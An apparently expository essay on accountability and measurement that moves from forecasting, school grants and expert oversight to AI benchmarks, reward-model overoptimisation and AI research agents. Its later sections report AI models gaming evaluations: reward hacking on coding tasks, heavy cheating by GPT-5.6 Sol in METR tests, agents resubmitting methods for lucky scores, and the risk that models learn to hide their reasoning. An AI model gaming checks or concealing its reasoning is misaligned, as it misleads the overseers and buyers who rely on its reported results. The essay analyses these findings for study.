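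In a later experiment, Welton Chang, Tetlock and their co-authors (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their reasoning, both or neither. All three accountable groups forecast more accurately than the group that wasn't accountable. People accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which helped others forecast more accurately. People accountable for both had some of each advantage.

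Forecasting suits judgement by results unusually well, because everyone eventually learns what happened and a good scoring rule is hard to game. A common rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, and the lowest score is best. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 0.7, her expected score is

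0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A forecaster's Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the probability she reports and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If she believes the event has a 70% chance, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.3 if she reports 1, and 0.25 if she reports 0.5. Her best strategy is therefore to report what she really thinks, and she can improve her expected score only by forecasting better. Few institutions have a measure like this. A school that answers for its test scores, for example, can raise them by drilling pupils.

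### The Ugandan school grants

Publicity can also work outside the laboratory. In the early 1990s Uganda's government paid primary schools a per-pupil grant through district officials. The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson surveyed 250 schools and found that, between 1991 and 1995, schools received on average only 13% of the money meant for them. The government then began publishing the amounts it sent to each district in newspapers, so that head teachers and parents could see what their schools should receive. The share that reached schools rose from about a fifth in 1995 to more than four fifths in 2001.

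Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement came from the newspapers. Reinikka and Svensson found that schools closer to a newspaper outlet, whose head teachers knew more about the grants, gained more after the campaign began. This is better evidence of the campaign's effect than the overall rise, although schools near an outlet may have differed from remote ones in other ways. In a 2007 paper for the Center for Global Development, Paul Hubbard argued that popular accounts gave the campaign too much credit, because Uganda was reforming its education system and public finances at the same time. For example, it made primary education largely free in 1997. The campaign probably helped, but we can't attribute the whole rise to it.

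Even a large effect in Uganda would be consistent with most of Nguyen's argument. A head teacher can compare the sum in the newspaper with the sum in the school's account without special training, and the officials who kept the money weren't using expertise that outsiders failed to appreciate. Nguyen also thinks transparency is usually appropriate for people with political power. The case does count against any general presumption that publicity is harmful, since the alternative in Uganda was to trust officials under whom most of the money never reached schools.

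### Do organisations measure too little?

Some managers would go further than defending publicity in particular cases. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* argues that organisations hurt themselves and their customers by undervaluing metrics. It says that poor leaders settle for uninformative indicators, and critics then blame measurement for the leaders' failures. It also predicts that richer data will shrink the part of an organisation's work that can't be measured.

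The article supports its argument by naming successful firms that are devoted to their metrics, such as Google, Amazon and Netflix. This is weak evidence, because unsuccessful firms may have been just as devoted to theirs. The magazine produced the series in collaboration with TCS, an information technology company that stands to gain if firms buy more data systems. The historian Jerry Muller, one of the critics the article answers, objects only to excessive and inappropriate measurement, so the two sides may disagree less than the title suggests.

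The point about better data is more persuasive. If the children's hospital followed every baby it sent home, it could find out which doctors' instincts were reliable and would need the fever rule less. But someone would still have to decide how many unnecessary admissions were acceptable. Unlike a children's hospital, the firms named also have customers who can leave and a main goal, profit, that is unusually easy to count.

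### Chains of trust

Outsiders who can't judge an expert directly may be able to judge someone who can. Nguyen takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A layperson can't tell which theoretical physicists to believe, but can see that aeroplanes stay in the air, and so trusts the engineers who build them. The engineers trust certain materials scientists, who trust certain applied physicists, who trust certain theoretical physicists. Each field overlaps with the next, so people in one can recognise good work in the other.

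A chain becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each group has a 90% chance of choosing the right experts in the next field, the chance that all three links from engineers to theoretical physicists are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. Several separate chains leading to the same physicists would be more reassuring, as long as they didn't all depend on the same mistake.

In *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020), Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no test that non-experts can use and no chain linking it to a field that has one. He thinks morality and art are plausible examples. A beginner in such a field may choose a bad expert, use that expert's advice to choose others and become more confident as they all agree. Kitcher's method would therefore have done little to help an arts agency whose overseers doubted its taste.

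Even in science, outsiders can use the method to judge which fields to trust, but not which institutions. Heart surgery was a sound discipline when far too many children were dying after operations at Bristol, so patients there needed someone to check that hospital.

### Who watches the regulators?

Expert regulators could do that. O'Neill proposed something similar called "intelligent accountability". Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves and would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence.

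Nguyen replies that the same problem then arises with the regulators. If regulators use their expertise, the public can't follow their reasoning either, and some may be lenient with an industry because they hope to work for it later. If the public makes the regulators justify themselves in simple terms, that restricts their judgement just as it restricted the doctor's. He adds that the closer overseers are to the people they oversee, the better they understand the work and the less reason outsiders have to trust them. A university can ask one philosophy department to assess another's students, but that won't satisfy a legislator who thinks all philosophy is worthless.

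The public can still find it easier to judge a regulator than the institutions it oversees. A country may have hundreds of hospitals and one regulator. The public can't assess the regulator's medical opinions, but it can check who pays the regulator, whether its staff go on to work for hospitals and how often it finds fault with one. These tests are imperfect, since a regulator could find fault with a few small hospitals for show, but they are much easier for the public than judging thousands of admissions.

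Regulators also don't need to watch everything. Nguyen concludes that public scrutiny works best as an occasional intervention, and the same could be true of expert scrutiny. If outside paediatricians reviewed a random 5% of the hospital's admissions, a doctor who admitted ten babies a year as favours would have a 40% chance of having at least one of those cases examined (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a doctor who admitted 30 would have a 79% chance. Doctors wouldn't have to justify the other 95% of admissions to an outsider, so a doctor could admit a baby because he looks wrong to her. If the reviewers picked that case, she would have to explain it only to people who have seen babies like him.

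## AI systems judged by automatic tests, 2023 to 2026

Expert review is slow, so people who compare AI systems mostly rely on benchmarks that a computer can mark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To find out whether a new system programs better than an old one, a tester can give both the same 500 programming tasks and count how many each completes.

Benchmarks appeal to outsiders for much the same reasons as the overhead ratio does. They take little work to run, because nobody has to read the answers and the same tests work for every new system. Another tester who repeats them should get about the same result. A buyer, a funder or a journalist who can't program can still see that a score of 80% is higher than one of 70%. AI companies regularly cite such scores to show their progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would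 get rejected*.

People who evaluate AI systems may come to treat a system's score as if it were the ability they want to measure, and developers who want to build a capable system may instead train one to score well. These substitutions are separate, so a score can mislead a buyer even if the developer never trained for the test. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) similarly distinguishes AI systems with badly specified objectives from overseers who lack information about what a system does, and fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other.

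Software provides good evidence about the evaluators' mistake because researchers can compare test results with the judgement of programmers who would have to maintain the code.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI system can repair software. Its tasks are faults that people have already repaired in 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. When a user reports a fault in such a project, a programmer may submit a proposed change, called a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project.

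The scoring has four steps:

1. The AI system receives the report of the fault and the code as it stood before the repair.
2. It writes a patch without seeing the tests.
3. A computer applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set failed on the old code and should now pass. The other passed on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

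Some of the original tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the 500 it considered sound as SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025 the best systems solved 40 to 52% of those 500, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A year later the best score was 80.9%.

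### OpenAI drops two benchmarks

By then progress had slowed to a six-point rise in the best score over six months, and OpenAI asked whether the models or the tasks were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found.

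The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions, so a correct repair under any other name would fail. In another, the original programmer had repaired three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the instructions mentioned only one.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen benchmark material during training. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a setting that wasn't in the instructions, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For at least some tasks, each of the three could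 reproduce the original repair or exact details of the instructions.

A score can be too low because of unfair tests or too high because of contamination. Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks are unfair and 418 are sound. System A solves 90% of the sound tasks and none of the unfair ones, and scores 75%. System B solves 85% of the sound tasks, but also passes half of the unfair ones because their answers were in its training data. It scores 79% and ranks above A, although A is better at repairing software.

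OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had a commercial reason to stop, since METR notes that Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model, and anyone can read the tests it criticised. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, without examining 362 of them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

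OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and software engineers then examined these tasks separately, with a researcher reviewing the agents' findings and five engineers assigned to each task.

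| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Best score at the time of the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Tasks that reviewers examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks they judged flawed | 82 (16% of the set) | 200 according to the agents (27%), 249 according to the engineers (34%) |

For 9.4% of the tasks in Pro, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. About another 25% had other flaws, mostly ones that could make a correct repair fail. If all of those tasks had been impossible, no system could have scored above about 75%, yet the best scored 80.3%. Either some of the tasks were fairer than the engineers thought, or models were passing them by luck or from memory.

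The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had meanwhile been tracking progress on SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the center checked its method by reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported its results honestly. But two testers who use the same flawed tasks should get the same misleading score, so their agreement doesn't make the benchmark a better measure of programming ability.

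OpenAI's audits are evidence that it had not fully succumbed to surrogation. A company that could no longer tell a benchmark score from the ability it was meant to measure would have had no reason to check whether they differed. But OpenAI looked closely only after scores had reached about 80%, when the benchmarks had little room left to show progress. It had also replaced one benchmark with another built in much the same way, from old repairs and tests that programmers had written for another purpose. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing AI.

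### Would a maintainer accept the code?

OpenAI's first audit examined tasks that a model often failed. METR instead asked whether code that passes the tests is any good.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's patches passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches closely and found that none was fit to merge as it stood.

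Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time a whole task took by hand. So the model had done useful work, but less than its pass rate suggested. The sample was tiny, and METR's staff had to guess what the maintainers would have accepted. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards.

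METR's follow-up in March 2026 addressed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. About half of the patches that passed the automatic tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers.

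METR also had the maintainers review 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect result. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without this adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

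Sometimes the maintainers objected only to untidy code, but in other cases the patch broke something else or failed to repair the fault. Patches that pass the tests can therefore contain serious errors as well as poor style. The maintainers much less often found that the tests had rejected a valid repair. They found this in only one of the 27 tasks whose failed patches they reviewed. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing. Also, even when a task has an unfair test, the patches that fail it can deserve to fail.

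The study probably understates what the models could contribute to a real project. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after a maintainer criticises it. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dated from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR also found that the maintainers' ratings were improving more slowly than the test scores, but this result was weak and disappeared when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

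A gap of this kind can change which system looks best. Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks.

| System | Patches that pass the tests | Patches that maintainers would accept | Passing patches that need more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The public table ranks A first, but B is the better choice for a company that wants code it can use immediately, because B provides ten more acceptable patches than A. Real systems may well differ in this way, since METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

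A may still be better for a company whose programmers will finish its work. If fixing a passing patch takes *r* minutes and doing a failed task by hand takes *w* minutes, A leaves 35*r* + 30*w* minutes of work and B leaves 15*r* + 40*w*. A leaves less work whenever *r* is less than half of *w*. In METR's small 2025 sample, *r* was about a third of *w*, which would favour A. A buyer therefore needs to know whether programmers will finish the work, as well as how much of the code maintainers would accept.

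In 2025 METR published a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models were already solving about half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR says the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

### Does the score measure the ability?

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale gives consistent readings, but it would have no construct validity as a test of intelligence.

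For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2024 and found 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, AI systems that produce text and code. A team of 29 experts examined how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. A benchmark without such evidence may still be good, but readers have to assume from its name that a test of "reasoning" measures reasoning.

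A benchmark can also be invalid even when every question on it is fair. Some researchers borrow questions from mathematics competitions that ban calculators and therefore use numbers that are easy to work with. Language models have tended to struggle with large numbers, so a model could do well on these questions and still get a company's accounts wrong.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose a system would solve 80% of the tasks that a benchmark's designers might have chosen. On a random 500 of them, it could easily score anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. A lead of two points may be luck, but a published table still ranks one system above the other, much as the law school rankings did with nearly equal schools.

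The review left out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review. A single expert assessed most of the papers, and when two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The percentages are therefore approximate, though more careful reviewing would be unlikely to raise the 16% figure above half.

### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can also get a flattering result by taking a fair test many times and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice at Chatbot Arena, which had become the best-known public ranking of language models. Visitors to its website enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena calculates each model's score from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

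Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately, without having to release them all or publish their scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten and academic laboratories tested none.

Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and chance typically moves each copy's score by about ten points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,220 on average. If the company publishes only that score, its model will look about 20 points better than an equally good model that a rival entered once.

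Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also ran simulations but reported the results inconsistently. In one place they say that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't tell how much Meta gained.

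Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said their experience as participants had prompted the study.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it published a score only for the model that a company released. The programmer Simon Willison thought this missed the point, because a company could still use the scores to choose which version to release and leave the others unpublished. In a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as visitors cast new votes. It also alleged factual errors in the paper and, according to The Decoder, denied that submitting more versions automatically brings an advantage.

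LMArena is partly right. If a model gains 20 points by luck in its first 2,000 votes, the error will shrink to about ten points after 4,000 votes in total and to about four after 10,000. But more votes remove only luck. If a company tests 27 versions that really differ and releases the one that voters like best, that version will stay ahead. Its score would then accurately measure what Arena visitors like, which may differ from what a hospital or a bank needs. Whether the score reflects those needs is a question of construct validity, which more votes can't settle.

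Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. LMArena instead promised to say publicly that any developer could test several versions. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. These changes make the rules fairer, but a large company can still afford to build many more versions than a university laboratory can.

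### One scoring choice and three results

The people who run a test also have to decide what counts as success. METR found how much this decision can matter in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a system more than 100 software tasks of different lengths, measured in hours of skilled human work, and estimates the length at which the system succeeds half the time. It calls this length the system's "time horizon".

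METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World gives the results under three rules.

| What METR did with cheating attempts | Sol's estimated time horizon |
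|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Suppose Sol makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds in four without cheating, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the attempts with cheating are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Sol's time horizon is therefore shorter than the length of these tasks under the usual rule and longer under the other two. The choice of rule has the greatest effect among the longest tasks, where METR has the fewest results.

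The usual rule makes the most sense for a buyer, who gets no finished work when a system cheats. But Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours understates its ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts discards much of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the range for the middle figure is so wide. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

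A newspaper could accurately report either that Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, or that Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Both claims came from the same test, but a reader would need to know the rule about cheating to see that. METR explained the problem openly, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

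### What automatic tests do well

Buyers still have reason to prefer test scores to developers' descriptions of their own systems. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, announced a model called Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world and published benchmark scores to support the claim. Within days, independent testers ran the released model on the same benchmarks and could not reproduce his results. If Shumer had claimed only that the model impressed experts, he would have been much harder to prove wrong.

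Outsiders can also correct automatic tests. Engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench because they could read its instructions and tests, whereas nobody can inspect a maintainer's intuition in the same way. However, a public benchmark can easily end up in a developer's training data, as SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark. This should reduce contamination, but outsiders then have to trust whoever keeps the tasks, and AI companies have an interest in the results.

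Expert judgement also takes a lot of time. OpenAI needed more than 5,000 reviews just to choose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified. If a maintainer takes 20 minutes to judge a patch, judging one system's answers to all 500 tasks would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Companies release new systems every few weeks. Experts are inconsistent too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted, although they may have been applying newer standards and couldn't run the usual automatic checks. A ranking based on one maintainer's opinion could depend heavily on who that maintainer was.

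Evaluators could combine the two methods by running the automatic tests on every patch and sending maintainers a random sample of those that pass. Suppose systems A and B from the earlier example each attempt 500 tasks, with A passing 350 and B passing 300. Maintainers would accept half of A's passing patches and three quarters of B's. A sample of 100 passing patches from each system would almost certainly reveal that difference. At 20 minutes a patch, reviewing both samples would take about 67 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000 patches. Including some human-written patches that the projects had already merged, as METR did, would also show how strict the maintainers were.

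## AI trained on checkable success, and AI used for research, 2022 to 2026

A maintainer who needs 20 minutes to judge a patch is far too slow to mark answers for training an AI system. Each training run in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) required marks for about 61,000 answers, and those runs were small. At 20 minutes an answer, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to mark a single run.

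Developers therefore leave the marking to computers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. A verifiable reward is one that a program can work out by checking the answer. Training on mathematics problems, for example, repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer.
2. It writes out its working and a final answer.
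3. A program compares the final answer with the known one, and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that responses that did better than expected become more likely.

The program does not check the working. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a plain-language guide to this kind of training, presents this as its great advantage, because people often can't show the best way to reach an answer but can recognise the answer when they see it. The drawback is that a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

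The method suits fields where a program can check success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. No program can reliably check whether a letter of condolence is kind. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) adapts open-ended tasks to the method by turning them into multiple-choice questions, but a model might learn to pick the kinder of two letters without learning to write a kind letter.

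The usual alternative is a reward model, a second AI model that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model in different ways and compared them.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems, marked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
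| Chat requests, marked by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The first two columns give the share of problems solved. The last column gives how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a rival's, adjusted for length. Training on checkable mathematics also improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. More surprisingly, training with the reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training with the program. The program had a clearer advantage only on the hardest competition problems. The models were small, so the results may not hold for the largest systems, and an AI judge's preferences are a proxy for what people like.

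### When the judge is another model

A reward model can give high scores to bad answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers rely too heavily on one. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on the labels it produced. They could then raise a small model's score and track the gold score as a check.

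One way to push is best-of-n selection. The AI system writes *n* answers, and the small reward model picks the one it rates highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moved the answers from those of the starting model with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers a 50% chance and the changed one gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is

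0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

It is zero if the two models behave identically. For best-of-n selection it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality (here, the gold score) follows

*d*(*a* − *b*·*d*).

The number *a* is how fast quality rises at first, and *b* is how strongly further selection reduces it. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score could not tell when to stop.

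Those values of *a* and *b* are invented to show the shape of the curve. To reach a *d* of 5, the reward model would have to choose from about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, so the larger experiment was a fair test of it.

Random error alone probably can't explain the fall in quality. If a proxy score is true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally, then on average half of each extra point on the proxy is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors did not fit these assumptions or another variant also contributed. One possibility is the extremal variant, in which a reward model that judges ordinary answers well misjudges unusual ones.

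*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the achievable improvement by at most about 41%.

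Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how far a model moves from its starting point, and let it move further only as they collect more data. Others have reduced the damage by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain answers cautiously. But Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model in place of people, so developers can't use their results to predict exactly when real users would start to find the answers worse.

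### Passing the check without doing the task

When a program checks the answers, there is no reward model to exploit. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the only remaining failure is an answer that passes the check without being correct. This is still a large problem, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench tests.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that many checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests try three lists. A program that gets one wrong is faulty, but a program that gets all three right may be able to sort any list, or it may contain only the three answers.

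Storing the answers would be reward hacking, a form of gaming in which an AI system earns its reward in a way that technically satisfies the rules but defeats their purpose. Taucher (2025) quotes a report in which Anthropic gives this definition and says an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to take such shortcuts.

Anthropic has also tested models on coding problems that have no honest solution, which makes cheating easier to recognise. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20% when told not to. The figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were 45% and 37.5%. These rates probably overstate how often the models cheat on tasks they can do, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible one.

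Developers can look for signs of cheating in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But penalising that reasoning can teach the model to hide its reasons, and Anthropic says it does not train on such reasoning.

### Two tests of AI researchers

AI systems now also do research, and there too it matters whether a program can grade the result. Two studies from 2026 mainly used Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent that could run code and work through a long task by itself. The agents did well in one study and badly in the other.

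In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, AI agents tried to reduce ten faults in small AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents at a time worked on one fault for up to 48 hours, with a clear score to raise. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the small model, spent about half an hour training it, received a score and tried again.

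The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, an evaluation program calculated the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the new method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others.

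The researchers also used two audit measures. The first was a benchmark that the agents never saw, on which the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The second was Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, which showed improvement in almost every case. The first audit was slightly compromised because the researchers used it to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to others.

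In a separate trial, an agent that used Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an audit measure.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Entering many copies of a model on Chatbot Arena can raise a company's best score in the same way. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might have succeeded.

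The agents' methods also outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and improve it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each fault, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no score to raise. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and additional computing power. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

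The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model has learned from. After a few methods failed, it concluded that no method of that type would work, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents could get feedback from AI reviewers, but their own reviewer never accepted a draft. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

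Chen and colleagues' agents could respond to a bad score by changing the method, and could have a new score after half an hour of training. This made a bad score more useful to them than a rejection was to the agents in the other study, which knew their paper was weak but still had to work out what a better one would look like.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by the agents, which dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted. The agents failed instead because they judged poorly what was worth doing.

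The evidence comes from only two papers. The graders knew that an AI system had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions. The two studies also differ in many ways besides the score, including the difficulty of the work and the number of attempts. A cleaner test would give agents the same question with and without a score to raise.

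### Research that no number can judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided research by how people evaluate it. ("Alignment" here means making AI systems behave as people intend.) In "number go up" research, people try to improve a clear figure. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but they can run more experiments to settle disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for making AI safe, they can only think and argue, and may never find out who was right.

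Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual research, because people have a weak record of judging it. He is more hopeful about normal science, and suggests automating that first and using it to find better ways to check other research.

Chen and colleagues' agents did "number go up" research. Kirgis and colleagues set questions closer to normal science, since the agents could test their ideas, but the agents still failed. One explanation is that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement, as a reader argued in the LessWrong comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. An experiment can show that one method failed, but a researcher still has to decide whether that failure is evidence against other methods.

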